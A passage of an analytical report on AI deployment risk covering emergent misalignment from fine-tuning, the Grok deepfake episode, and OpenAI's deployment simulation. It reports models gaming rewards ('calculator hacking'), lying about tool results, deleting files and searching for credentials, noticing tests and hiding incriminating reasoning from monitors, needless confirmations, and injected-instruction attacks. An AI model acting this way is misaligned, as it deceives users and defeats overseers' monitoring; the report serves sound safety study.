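A prompt that triggers misalignment can look innocent. Some developers use "inoculation prompting", which adds an instruction during training that excuses bad behaviour, so that the model doesn't learn to misbehave in general. Dubiński's team trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The model then behaved well with no system prompt, but gave misaligned answers when a prompt told it to be "a maximally truth-seeking AI". The same prompt had no such effect on the original GPT-4.1. The team reports that Anthropic has used inoculation prompting to train its production models, but also found that the side effect is weaker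 when the training more closely resembles Anthropic's.

The same output can do far more harm when a model has tools. Betley and colleagues describe a fine-tuned model that might list harmless things it would do as ruler of the world and include a command that deletes everything on a computer. The command is only an odd line of text in a chat window, but a model that ran it in a terminal would cause the same accident that GPT-5.6 Sol's users reported, or a worse one.

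A chatbot's memory adds text to the prompt, so it could presumably also act as a trigger. Dubiński's team fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. When the user was bored on a fishing trip, 8.7 per cent of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip. If a chatbot had stored that someone works on a trawler, every conversation with that person might contain the same cue.

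### Who should answer for the modified model

A hospital that rewires an insulin pump can't blame the manufacturer for the overdose, and one could argue that a customer who retrains a model is likewise responsible for everything that follows. This is right about the training data, because a developer can't foresee what thousands of businesses will put in it. Only the law firm knows which contracts it used and what its product will do, so it should check the examples and test the finished model, in addition to anything the law requires.

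But the comparison with the pump is partly unfair to the customer. OpenAI sells fine-tuning as a service, like a pump manufacturer selling the tools for the rewiring, and it knows far more about the model than its customers do. A law firm could not reasonably have discovered emergent misalignment by itself, whereas a developer can measure it once for everyone who uses the model. It seems fair to make the developer responsible for finding out how the model responds to fine-tuning and telling customers, and the customer responsible for what they do with that information.

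The customer would need the results of those fine-tuning tests for the exact version they are buying, broken down by behaviour. They would also need test questions from outside their own field and a list of any inoculation prompts the developer used, so that they can try similar wording. Schreiber and Goldstein want companies that offer fine-tuning to give customers access to versions saved partway through training, so that customers can choose an earlier one. They found that training GPT-4o with much smaller adjustments at each step was a partial substitute, removing about three-quarters of the misalignment and keeping nearly all of the task performance.

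Some of the information has to come from whoever supplied the training examples. Many businesses now train models on examples written by another model, and reading them may not reveal a problem. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers had a misaligned model write sequences of numbers, then removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Training on the remaining numbers could still make another model misaligned. A customer therefore needs to know which model wrote the data and whether anyone had fine-tuned it.

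The law firm could run a fairly simple test of its own by putting unrelated questions to the original and the fine-tuned model, with and without its contract template, and comparing the answers. With 100 answers, it would almost certainly notice a fault that appears 6 per cent of the time, but in about two tests out of three it would miss one that appears 0.41 per cent of the time.

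## Grok's image tool: a usage policy as a safety measure

A customer who fine-tunes a model, like the law firm with its contracts, is still bound by the developer's usage policy. How much that policy protects people depends on what the developer builds to enforce it. In late December 2025, xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, gave users of the social network X an easy way to make images that its own rules prohibited. Within two weeks, Grok had posted millions of sexualised images, including altered photos of real women and children.

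### What a policy can do

A usage policy gives the developer grounds for closing an account and makes it harder for the user to call the closure unfair. It also shifts some responsibility to users, since someone who breaks a rule they agreed to cannot easily blame the developer. The developer may even sue them. According to Sostav's *xAI подала в суд на пользователя за создание запрещенных дипфейков* (2026), xAI sued a user in July 2026 over prohibited deepfakes (realistic AI-made images of real people), seeking compensation and a lifetime ban on the account.

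The company's engineers can use a written rule to decide which requests the model should refuse, and its reviewers can use it to decide what to take down. But the rule is only a warning until someone trains the model to refuse, filters its output or removes the feature. Until then, an image model will produce a forbidden picture as readily as a permitted one.

### What xAI had prohibited and tested

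xAI's acceptable use policy (2025), which took effect on 2 January 2025, banned "depicting likenesses of persons in a pornographic manner" and "the sexualization or exploitation of children". The penalty was action against the user's account, up to termination. Insurance Journal's *Chatbot Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026) confirms that the policy still banned sexualising children a year later, when Grok was publishing images that did so.

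The rule on adults was less clear. A picture of a colleague in a bikini is not obviously pornographic, though it might have broken a more general ban on violating someone's privacy. The current version, dated 14 August 2026, is much more explicit. The company, by then renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence, prohibits "undressing or nudifying real persons" and altering anyone's likeness to show them in an intimate or sexual context (SpaceXSI (2026)).

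xAI had also tested for part of this hazard. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), last updated three months before the episode, covers a language model that X used on its platform. The company measured how often the model helped with twelve kinds of serious crime, including the creation of child sexual abuse material. The rate was 0.00, and it stayed there when a user tried a jailbreak, meaning a prompt designed to get round the safeguards. xAI also had filters that rejected requests for such material, and concluded that the model presented a low risk of malicious use.

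The twelve categories don't include sexual images of adults made without their consent, and the card reports no test of image editing. The words of an editing request may be harmless on their own, so a filter that checks only the text can't detect the harm in "put her in a bikini", which depends on the photo. xAI's refusal policy also required the model to decline requests that showed "clear intent" to cause severe harm, but a five-word joke about a stranger's photo shows little sign of such intent.

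X could also have listed the hazard in the risk assessments that European Union law requires very large platforms to carry out every year. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that X had produced three of these assessments and that none of them covered Grok, although it was built into the platform. In one, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

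### From 29 December to 14 January

On 29 December 2025, X gave users a feature for altering real photos, according to an article from The Independent reposted by Newswav. Users could reply to someone's post, ask Grok to change the picture, and see the result in public a moment later. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a *New York Times* investigation, reports that interest surged on 31 December, when Musk, who controls both X and Grok's developer, xAI, shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok's account in the nine days from 31 December, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before.

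The French government complained on 2 January that Grok was producing "clearly illegal" content. Fatimah (2026) reported in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* that by the next day Grok's account had posted, "We've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them". A post by a chatbot is weak evidence of what its developer knows or is doing, and xAI did not answer reporters' questions at the time.

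X first restricted the tool on 8 January (9 January in some reports), when it limited image creation through Grok's account to paying users. The number of images fell a good deal. But paying users could still undress people in images, according to a Futurism timeline, and the web version of Grok went on producing graphic images for free.

On 14 January, sixteen days after the feature launched, X announced that it would no longer let anyone ask Grok's account for images of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then didn't answer most requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The new limits didn't apply to Grok's separate app or its website.

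### How many images

Three groups examined large numbers of the images. Grok produced 4.6 million images over eleven days, according to The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026). The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, drew a random sample from them. Bouchaud (2026) did a similar study, *Grok Unleashed*, for the research group AI Forensics, starting before the peak.

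| Who counted | Images examined | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 | 1–7 January | At least 41% were sexualised images of women, or 1.8 million of 4.4 million |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000 | 29 December–8 January | 65% were sexualised, or about 3 million of 4.6 million |
| Bouchaud | 20,000 | 25 December–1 January | 53% showed people in minimal clothing, mostly women |

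The first two estimates are closer than they look, because the *Times* counted only images of women, and the Center's figure for women alone was almost two million. The *Times* reached its similar number with different data and methods. This is a useful check because the Center campaigns against online hate, and Musk sued it in 2023 over earlier research on X. A judge dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending in January. The safest figure to quote is probably the *Times*'s 1.8 million, which its reporters called conservative.

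The estimate for children is much less certain. The Center found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, which scales up to about 23,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and judging age from a picture adds error that is harder to measure.

None of these studies could measure consent. The Center counted swimwear as sexualised, so its three million images presumably include some silly pictures that people requested of themselves, as Musk apparently did. The counts also leave out images people made privately with the app and the website. According to Indicator, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks child abuse images, found that people had used the app to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13.

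### The investigations

Canada has produced the clearest regulatory outcome so far. On 11 June, after a five-month investigation, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada published *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), in which Commissioner Philippe Dufresne found that both companies had broken the country's private-sector privacy law. According to JURIST's *Canada privacy watchdog says Grok generates explicit deepfakes without users’ valid consent* (2026), he held them responsible because they provided the service that collected people's personal information and turned it into deepfakes. He also found that the safeguards were still insufficient in June and recommended suspending the tool until better ones were in place.

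The companies rejected the findings, arguing that they had already removed illegal content and limited what users could do. BetaKit's *Elon Musk’s X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes* reports that they accepted some of Dufresne's recommendations. He can't force them to accept the rest, and he used the case to ask for the power to issue orders and fines.

Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, opened a case on 12 January against X, the social network where the images spread. Its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) was still open, with no finding, after an update on 14 October. Ofcom had discovered that some accounts without age checks could see pornography on X, a problem not directly related to Grok. X fixed this at once, and Ofcom then narrowed the case to illegal content. It can fine X up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue,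 whichever is greater. According to Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom decided in February that it had no jurisdiction over xAI, the company that built the tool.

The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced a formal investigation on 26 January into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok. The Commission had reached no decision by 3 December, when Vergnolle wrote that the case would show whether the law works at all. In February, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026) opened an inquiry into X's use of personal data. European Business Magazine's *EU Opens Formal Investigation Into X Over Grok’s Sexualised AI Deepfakes* also reports a French criminal raid on X's Paris offices and bans imposed by Indonesia and Malaysia.

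In the United States, Virginia and Oregon sued on 23 November, and neither court has ruled. Popular AI (2026), in *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*, explains that both states rely on consumer protection law and allege that the companies misled people about Grok's safeguards. A company's published rules can therefore count against it, because a parent who reads that it prohibits sexual images of real people may reasonably take that as a promise that the tool won't make them. Oregon also argues that offering the tool with such weak safeguards was unlawful in itself.

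X's safety team replied the same day that X and Grok prohibit this content, that users had deliberately got round the safeguards, and that the company had since tightened them. The claim about users poorly describes the first week of January, when a plain request in a public reply was enough. It may well describe some later cases, as *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (Clubic, 2026) reports that guides to getting round the limits were circulating openly by June.

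### Forbidden and easy

xAI could hardly say that it had failed to foresee the harm, having banned it in writing a year earlier. Websites that undress people in photos were also well known. The largest forum for fake sexual videos of real people had 43,000 of them at its peak in 2023, and Conger and colleagues report that Grok passed such collections within days.

Grok differed from the older sites in how little effort it took. To use those sites, someone had to find one, save a photo, upload it and then post the result elsewhere. Each step presumably put off a few people who were only mildly curious. On X, the photo was already there, and Grok's own account published the result where the woman's friends could see it.

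The company's response in January relied heavily on its rules for users. An X spokesperson, quoted by TechSpot, said that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. That rule seems reasonable for users. But a person who uploads an illegal picture already has it, while here the company's own system made the picture and posted it, and a policy written for users includes no penalty for that.

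Whether xAI chose weak safeguards on purpose is in dispute. *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports Virginia's allegation that the company saw "a market opportunity for more profits". On 6 January, X's head of product boasted of the highest engagement in the company's history, without mentioning the images. That shows the company benefited from the traffic, but not that it planned it. Understaffing would also explain much of the weakness in the safeguards. Vergnolle cites a report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

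### Four ways to enforce the same rule

A company could ban sexualised images of real people made without their consent, and all sexualised images of children. It can enforce that rule at four points.

| Means | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Model refusal | Requests the model recognises as sexual or abusive | Innocent wording, and false claims of consent |
| Output filter | Sexual images, however the user asked for them | Borderline images, and whether an adult agreed |
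| Removing the feature | Every edit in that product | The same tool in other products |
| Account action | People whom someone has reported or detected | First offences, new accounts and copies of the image |

Refusal is the least disruptive measure for the user, who gets an explanation and can ask for something else. It depends on the model interpreting both the photo and the request correctly, and on its training having targeted the right harm. Grok's switch from bikinis to leotards suggests that the January fix dealt with particular garments more than with the act of undressing a stranger. Reuters found that Grok would still make sexualised images after users had told it that the person did not consent, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). No model can verify consent, but a user's statement that the person did not consent is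 enough information for a model to refuse.

A filter on the finished image doesn't depend on how the user words the request. The *Times* investigation is fairly good evidence that such a filter was feasible. Its reporters used one AI model to find the images that contained women and another to pick out the sexual ones, then checked a selection by hand. X could have run something similar before each image was posted. A filter could also compare the edited picture with the original and block it if the person is wearing less.

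A filter that caught 95 per cent of 1.8 million images would still have let 90,000 through. A filter strict enough to do much better would also block a lot of ordinary beach photos, which seems acceptable when the tool is editing pictures of strangers.

Removing the feature leaves no safeguard to bypass, and it was clearly the right choice for the first days of January. X could have switched off photo editing on 2 January, when the French government complained, and brought it back once the safeguards worked. For a few weeks, users would have lost ordinary edits such as removing a lamp post from a holiday picture. A narrower version would let people edit only photos from their own accounts. Someone could still save a stranger's photo and post it as their own, but this would restore some of the effort that X had removed. The paywall only changed who could use the tool, so it didn't count as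 removing the feature.

The removal also has to cover every product that contains the tool. X's limits of 14 January left out Grok's own app and website. In June, *Wired* reporters still found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities on Grok.com. Some may have been old images that nobody had deleted, a separate problem that none of the first three measures would fix.

Account action was the only one of the four that xAI's policy spelled out, but there were far too many images to review. At ten seconds each, 1.8 million images would take one person 5,000 hours, or two and a half years of full-time work. Account action also comes too late for the woman in the picture, because other people can copy an image within minutes. It is still worth having, because a few people presumably made a great many of the images, and a ban stops them for at least as long as it takes to open a new account. The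 paywall may have made bans more effective, since a payment card is harder to replace than a free account.

### Uses that no filter can recognise

Developers still need policies even if they use filters, because the output alone may not reveal the harm, as with the plagiarised essay. In those cases, only a rule about purpose can separate harmful use from legitimate use.

SpaceXSI's current policy prohibits using its models for "high-stakes automated decisions" in areas such as credit, jobs and housing. Suppose a letting agent pastes in thirty applications for a flat and asks for a table that scores each applicant from 1 to 10. If the agent has read the applications and wants to check that they haven't missed anyone, this is ordinary office work. But if the agent's software automatically rejects everyone below 7, a family may be refused the flat because the model misread a payslip, and nobody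 will ever look at their application. Because the table is the same in both cases, a filter could only block both or allow both.

A written rule can forbid the second use while permitting the first. The rule is hard to enforce because the developer sees only the request and the table. But if a rejected tenant complains or a former employee talks, the developer has grounds for cutting off the letting agent. Some letting agents will obey the rule just because it exists, especially if their lawyers have read it. A policy is probably the best control the developer has over this kind of use, though the letting agent's own procedures matter more.

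Consent to an altered photo, like the letting agent's purpose, may not be evident from the output, since a picture that a woman made of herself for fun can be identical to one that a former boyfriend made to humiliate her. Refusing to put any real person in a bikini would only deprive the woman of a joke, whereas a chatbot that refused to make any table comparing people would not be much use in an office. For sexual images of children, a chatbot doesn't need to know the purpose, because no purpose that a user of X could have would make them acceptable.

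## Estimating what the list leaves out: OpenAI's deployment simulation

A usage policy or system card lists what might go wrong, but usually not how often, and it omits hazards that nobody thought of. OpenAI addresses both problems with a method it calls deployment simulation. Before releasing a model, OpenAI replays real past conversations, has the new model write the answers, and counts the bad ones. It uses the counts to forecast how often each known fault will occur, and searching the same answers may reveal faults that nobody had listed.

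Most safety tests in system cards can't provide such a forecast, because they use prompts chosen for their difficulty. A model that fails on 10 per cent of these prompts might fail in one ordinary conversation in a thousand, or one in a million.

### Replaying old conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, gives the most detailed account of the method. Suppose someone asked GPT-5.5 for a curry recipe, then how to adapt it for twelve guests, and then what the ingredients would cost. OpenAI picks one of the user's messages at random, say the third. It keeps the conversation through that message, removes GPT-5.5's answer and anything after it, and has GPT-5.6 answer instead.

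Graders then label the new answer. Each grader is another AI model with written instructions for recognising one kind of fault, such as harassment or a false claim to have finished a task. A separate automated audit searches the answers for kinds of fault not yet on the list, and OpenAI writes a grader for any it wants to track. If a grader flags 20 of 200,000 answers, the forecast rate for that fault is 10 per 100,000. After release, OpenAI can run the same graders on real conversations to see how close the forecast was.

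The conversations come from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and software removes identifying details first. For the research paper, the team analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. It left out temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and everything from ChatGPT Enterprise or from products that other companies build on OpenAI's models. A clinic that builds a booking assistant on one of these models therefore gets no forecast for its patients' messages.

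A random sample of real requests includes things that no tester would think of. Using real requests also makes it harder for the model to recognise a test, and a model that recognises one may behave better than usual. When the team asked GPT-5.2 to sort its own transcripts into real use and tests, it labelled as tests 5.4 per cent of real conversations, 5.1 per cent of simulated ones and at least 98.9 per cent of the transcripts from each group of conventional tests.

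### Imitating an agent's tools

Coding agents are harder to simulate because they spend much of their time running commands, and the result of each command affects what they do next. An unreleased model running commands on live systems might leak or delete real data, so a second AI model imitates the tools. If the agent runs a command to list files, the second model writes a plausible list.

The researchers showed an AI judge the real ending of a session beside a simulated one and asked which was real. At first, the judge chose the simulated ending only 11.6 per cent of the time. The researchers then let the simulating model see the original session, run commands in an isolated copy of the code as it had stood at the time, look up past commands and their results, and read network services without changing them. With these changes, the figure rose to 49.5 per cent, about what guessing would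 produce.

OpenAI reports 42 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The judge was now Sol, a newer model that may be better at spotting fakes, so the simulation hasn't necessarily got worse. Even a simulated session that looks real can be wrong about one important detail, such as whether last night's backup worked.

### What OpenAI forecast for GPT-5.6

OpenAI simulated only Sol, leaving out the two cheaper models in the family. It estimated that about 8.6 of every 100,000 answers Sol gives in ChatGPT would violate OpenAI's harassment policy. Even at this low rate, a billion answers would include about 86,000 violations. GPT-5.4's measured rate in the research paper was 63 per 100,000, but OpenAI has since changed how it runs the simulation, so the difference doesn't establish a sevenfold improvement.

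The card also gives the simulation's typical error as a multiple. If the real rate is 10, a simulated rate of either 15 or 6.7 is an error of 1.5 times. The median error was 1.2 times for forbidden content and 1.5 times for misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving the user. OpenAI calculated these figures by simulating GPT-5.5 on the model's own past conversations and comparing the results with what it had actually done. They therefore measure how well OpenAI can reproduce past behaviour. A forecast has a further source of error, because people may use a new model differently.

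OpenAI compared Sol with GPT-5.5 by simulating both on the same kind of traffic. This is sensible, because many faults in the simulation then cancel out. If it halves every rate, for example, the ratio between the two models stays the same. Four changes seemed larger than chance:

| Behaviour | Forecast change from GPT-5.5 to Sol |
|---|---|
| Forbidden sexual content | Up about 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of turns |
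| Bad answers on mental health | Down about 40%, from 0.03% to 0.02% of turns |
| False claims to have completed work | Down about 30% |
| Hiding uncertainty | Down 10% |

One or two of these changes may be noise. OpenAI's test allows a false alarm rate of up to 10 per cent for each category and doesn't correct for testing many categories. With 20 categories, as in the research paper, chance alone could produce about two "significant" changes.

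The audit of Sol's simulated answers found no new kinds of misaligned behaviour.

### How the forecasts compared with real traffic

The best test of the method so far is GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour and then measured them in about 700,000 real conversations. They revised the forecasts after the model's release, but before anyone on the team had looked at the results. A selection shows how much the accuracy varied, in cases per 100,000 turns:

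| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about what a tool did | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Hate | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Harassment | 56 | 37 | 63 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 13 | 11 | 32 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The forecast for lying about tools is impressive because the rate tripled between the two models, and OpenAI could have known this before release without designing a special test. The forecast for invented facts was much worse than assuming that nothing would change.

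The simulation did not clearly beat that assumption. It came closer to the actual rates than GPT-5.2's old rates did in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a shorter account for general readers, emphasises the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least 1.5 times, where the simulation was closer in 8. These categories matter most, but a developer doesn't know in advance which they will be, so it can't rely on the simulation only where it works well.

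The paper also reports a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and measured rates across three releases. This is less impressive than it sounds, because some faults are more than a hundred times as common as others and any sensible forecast will capture that difference. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that reuses GPT-5.2's rates.

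The simulation did better than OpenAI's existing safety tests, which use difficult prompts from real conversations. The rate of forbidden content had 13 large changes across three releases. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12, and the existing tests predicted seven. Three of the existing tests' six misses concerned extremism, where no model had failed any test prompt, so the tests couldn't show which model was worse.

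Most of the large errors came from the simulation's setup rather than from changes in what people asked. The team checked this by simulating GPT-5.4 on its own conversations, so the requests matched exactly and any remaining error had to come from the setup. With a perfect setup, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is good news for OpenAI because engineers can fix the setup but can't control what people will ask next month. The rates also varied a lot from week to week while the same model was in use, partly because OpenAI kept adjusting the system, so even a perfect forecast would describe only an average.

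Outsiders can run a less accurate version of the simulation with public data. The team replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to publication. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent data. They identified the better of two models 64 per cent of the time, which is not much better than guessing. But a regulator or a journalist could run this version without OpenAI's permission, and could use the same conversations to compare different companies' models.

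### Calculator hacking

The search for unlisted faults has succeeded once, with GPT-5.1. The model, which OpenAI released in November 2025, sometimes used its web browser to do a sum and then behaved as though it had searched for something. OpenAI calls this "calculator hacking". It is a form of reward hacking, in which a model learns behavior that is rewarded in training but isn't what its developers wanted. The sum may well be correct, but users may trust an answer more if they believe the model looked it up.

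None of OpenAI's earlier models in the series had shown calculator hacking, so it wasn't on any list. When the researchers later simulated GPT-5.1's release using conversations from before that release, their automated audit picked it out, so OpenAI could have found it in advance. The team is fairly modest about this result, and rightly so. It rests on one case, and calculator hacking had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in the study, so rarer faults would be harder to find.

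Even with calculator hacking on the list, the team underestimated how often it would occur. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35, 21 times as high. They suspect that large errors like this arose mainly because they had generated the answers with different software from the kind that runs ChatGPT, a mismatch they have since corrected.

OpenAI saw no calculator hacking in its simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol. This is encouraging, but the older version of the method had also predicted almost none for GPT-5.4.

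### What a clean test can show

Suppose a developer runs 100,000 trials and finds no failures of some kind. The true failure rate could be zero, or the developer could have been lucky. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three to estimate how high the true rate could plausibly be.

If the true failure rate is *p*, a single trial goes well with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent trials all go well with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate reasonably compatible with a clean run is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5 per cent. For large *n*, it is very close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. With 100,000 clean trials, the upper bound is about 3 in 100,000, and at any higher rate a clean run would happen less than 5 per cent of the time.

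A failure rate of 3 in 100,000 would produce 30,000 failures over a billion turns. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of weekly users, so it presumably handles a billion turns within days. To rule out a rate above 100 failures per billion turns, a developer would need 30 million trials without a failure.

The rule is valid only if the trials are independent, they resemble real use, and someone notices every failure. If the grader catches only half the failures, the bound doubles to 6 in 100,000. If the 100,000 trials come from 1,000 people who each had much the same conversation 100 times, they provide only as much evidence as a far smaller number of independent trials. And if the simulation makes a fault less likely, as it apparently did with calculator hacking, running more trials will not correct the bound.

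The standard has to be even weaker for unlisted faults, because an auditor who sees something odd once may not recognise it as a pattern. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would catch any new kind of misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times. They also allowed for up to ten new kinds and wanted no more than a 5 per cent chance of missing any of them. With 700,000 conversations, these assumptions gave a threshold of about 2.9 per 100,000, or 20 expected cases. The rule of three would have given 0.4 per 100,000. The search for an unknown fault was therefore about seven times less sensitive than a check for a known one, even on the generous assumption that ten examples are always enough.

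The audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. If the assumptions hold, probably no new kind occurred at a rate above that threshold. A fault just below it would still occur almost 29,000 times in a billion turns.

### Estimating the kinds nobody has seen

The rule of three applies to one kind of failure at a time. A developer might also want to know how many future failures will be of kinds it hasn't recorded. Good-Turing estimation, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed while breaking codes in the Second World War, gives a simple estimate.

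Suppose a developer has logged 1,000 failures and sorted them into kinds. Some kinds, such as invented facts, appear hundreds of times, and eight kinds appear only once. The estimate is the number of kinds seen once divided by the total number of failures:

8 / 1,000 = 0.8 per cent

About 0.8 per cent of the next failures should then be of a kind missing from the log. We can see why by setting aside one of the 1,000 failures at random and treating it as the newest. It would be of a new kind only if no other failure in the log were of the same kind, which is true of eight of the 1,000.

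If the model fails another 100,000 times, about 800 of those failures will be of kinds that the log doesn't contain. They could belong to three new kinds or to several hundred, and the formula doesn't estimate how many kinds there will be or how harmful the failures will be. The estimate is also rough because it is based on only eight failures, and the true share could easily be half as large or nearly twice as large.

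Good-Turing estimation assumes that future failures come from the same source as past ones, so it fails if the model, its users or its tools change. The estimate also depends on how finely people sort the log. "Deleted the wrong file" might be one kind of failure with 40 entries, or 40 kinds with one entry each if the analyst records the operating system, the command and the type of file. The log would look nearly complete with the broad category but far from complete with the narrow ones. A developer who published such an estimate would also need to publish the categories, and preferably choose them before counting.

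The estimate will also be too low if the log consists of complaints, because people rarely complain about some failures, such as a slowly growing delusion.

### Forecasting from smaller tests

According to OpenAI, its simulations can't be expected to measure anything rarer than one case in 200,000 messages. A fault just below that limit would occur about 5,000 times in a billion messages. A simulation of a million conversations has only about a 10 per cent chance of including a fault that happens once in 10 million.

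A developer can replay fewer sessions by choosing the ones where failures are likely. Suppose one coding session in 100 involves deleting something. If a developer replays 100,000 of those sessions and sees no wrongful deletion, the rule of three puts an upper bound of 3 in 100,000 on the rate of wrongful deletion in such sessions. Across all coding sessions, the bound is 100 times lower, at 3 in 10 million. A random sample of all coding sessions would need to include 10 million of them to establish the same bound.

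Williams and colleagues suggest this kind of skewed sampling, with a later correction for the skew, as a future improvement. The work they cite includes *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, a 2026 paper by Angell, Singhal and colleagues. The method depends on someone knowing where to look. Deletion commands are an obvious choice, but few people would have picked conversations about fishing trips before Dubiński's team showed that they could trigger misbehaviour in a fine-tuned model.

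Williams and colleagues also cite *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), in which Jones, Tong and colleagues extrapolate from small tests to large-scale use. For each test prompt, they estimate the chance that the model will produce a particular harmful answer, even when that chance is too small for the answer to appear in the test. They found that the highest chance in a set of prompts rises predictably as the set grows. Engineers similarly estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of river levels.

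In a simplified example with invented numbers, the worst of 100 prompts has a 1 in 10 million chance of producing instructions for a dangerous chemical, the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in a million chance, and the worst of 10,000 has a 1 in 100,000 chance. If the pattern continues, the worst of 10 million prompts has a 1 in 100 chance. A developer could then anticipate the risk at that scale, even though the test produced no harmful answer.

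Jones's team made useful forecasts for up to about a thousand times as many prompts as they had tested. The method needs a specific harmful behaviour to measure, so it can estimate how often a listed hazard will happen but can't find an unlisted one. The forecasts also depend on later prompts being similar to the test prompts.

### Where the estimates break

All of these methods rely on data from past use, and AI companies keep adding new uses. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, gained an appendix on 29 September about "dots", always-on agents that run on the new model. Old question-and-answer conversations are a poor guide to how an agent will behave when it works all day without being asked. New tools cause the same problem on a smaller scale. If an agent gains access to a payment system, the tool simulator has no record of how people's payments usually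 go, or of how the model behaves when one fails.

People who attack a model on purpose are also badly represented in a random sample. In the same card, OpenAI reports tests in which Gray Swan, a security company, hid malicious instructions in material that an agent reads while working. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated success rate was 27 per cent against GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5 per cent against GPT-6 Astra. If one attempt in a million works, an attacker can look for it, use it repeatedly and post it online, which makes last month's failure rate a very poor guide to future failures.

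The graders are another weak point. OpenAI uses the same graders for the forecast and for the check against real traffic, so the two results can agree and still be wrong. Even a small grading error rate matters for harassment because it is so rare. A grader that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would produce 10 false alarms per 100,000 turns, more than the 8.6 harassment violations that OpenAI forecast. OpenAI validated its graders but acknowledges that they may be imperfect.

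Graders also find only what someone has told them to look for. The 20 categories in the research paper don't include sycophancy. One covers answers that reinforce delusional beliefs, so it would probably have caught the worst of what GPT-4o wrote in April 2025, but not its praise for a terrible business plan, which the audit would have had to find.

To detect deception, the graders read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than Sol to write down incriminating reasoning, so a fall in flagged deception could partly mean that the graders could see less of it. Astra also seemed to notice the simulation more often. In simulated coding tasks, it showed signs in its reasoning of suspecting a test 9.6 per cent of the time, compared with 2.8 per cent for Sol and 0.76 per cent in the original sessions, which came from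 a mixture of models. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model showed such signs, Astra still had 57 per cent fewer severe flags than Sol. That is reassuring, but it only accounts for suspicion that a model writes down. The trend is not reassuring, because by OpenAI's own account the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed still more awareness of being in a test, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

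Even an accurate count of failures can be a poor measure of harm. If a harassing answer did $1 of damage and an agent destroyed $1 million of property once in 10 million turns, then over a billion turns, harassment would do $86,000 of damage at OpenAI's forecast rate, and the agent would do $100 million. A simulation of a million turns would find about 86 cases of harassment but would have a 90% chance of missing the fault that does almost all the damage. The damage figures and the agent's failure rate are made up, but in many kinds of accident rare failures do most of the harm. This is the main reason OpenAI still needs targeted tests. OpenAI describes the simulation as a complement to them.

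### What happened after the GPT-5.6 forecast

OpenAI's forecast for GPT-5.6 correctly predicted the most important change in coding work, a rise in severe unwanted actions, which OpenAI's monitoring of real internal use also showed. The file deletions that customers reported in July were the same general kind of behaviour. They are weaker evidence for the forecast because nobody has published a rate for customers and the forecast did not point to the particular command or setting involved.

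The text of the July card left out Sol's rate of severe actions, but the September card for Astra supplies it. OpenAI ran both models on the same 54,218 simulated coding tasks, and its monitor flagged 73 severe actions by Sol, or about one per 740 tasks, and 34 by Astra. Astra had fewer flags overall, but it searched for login credentials more often than Sol.

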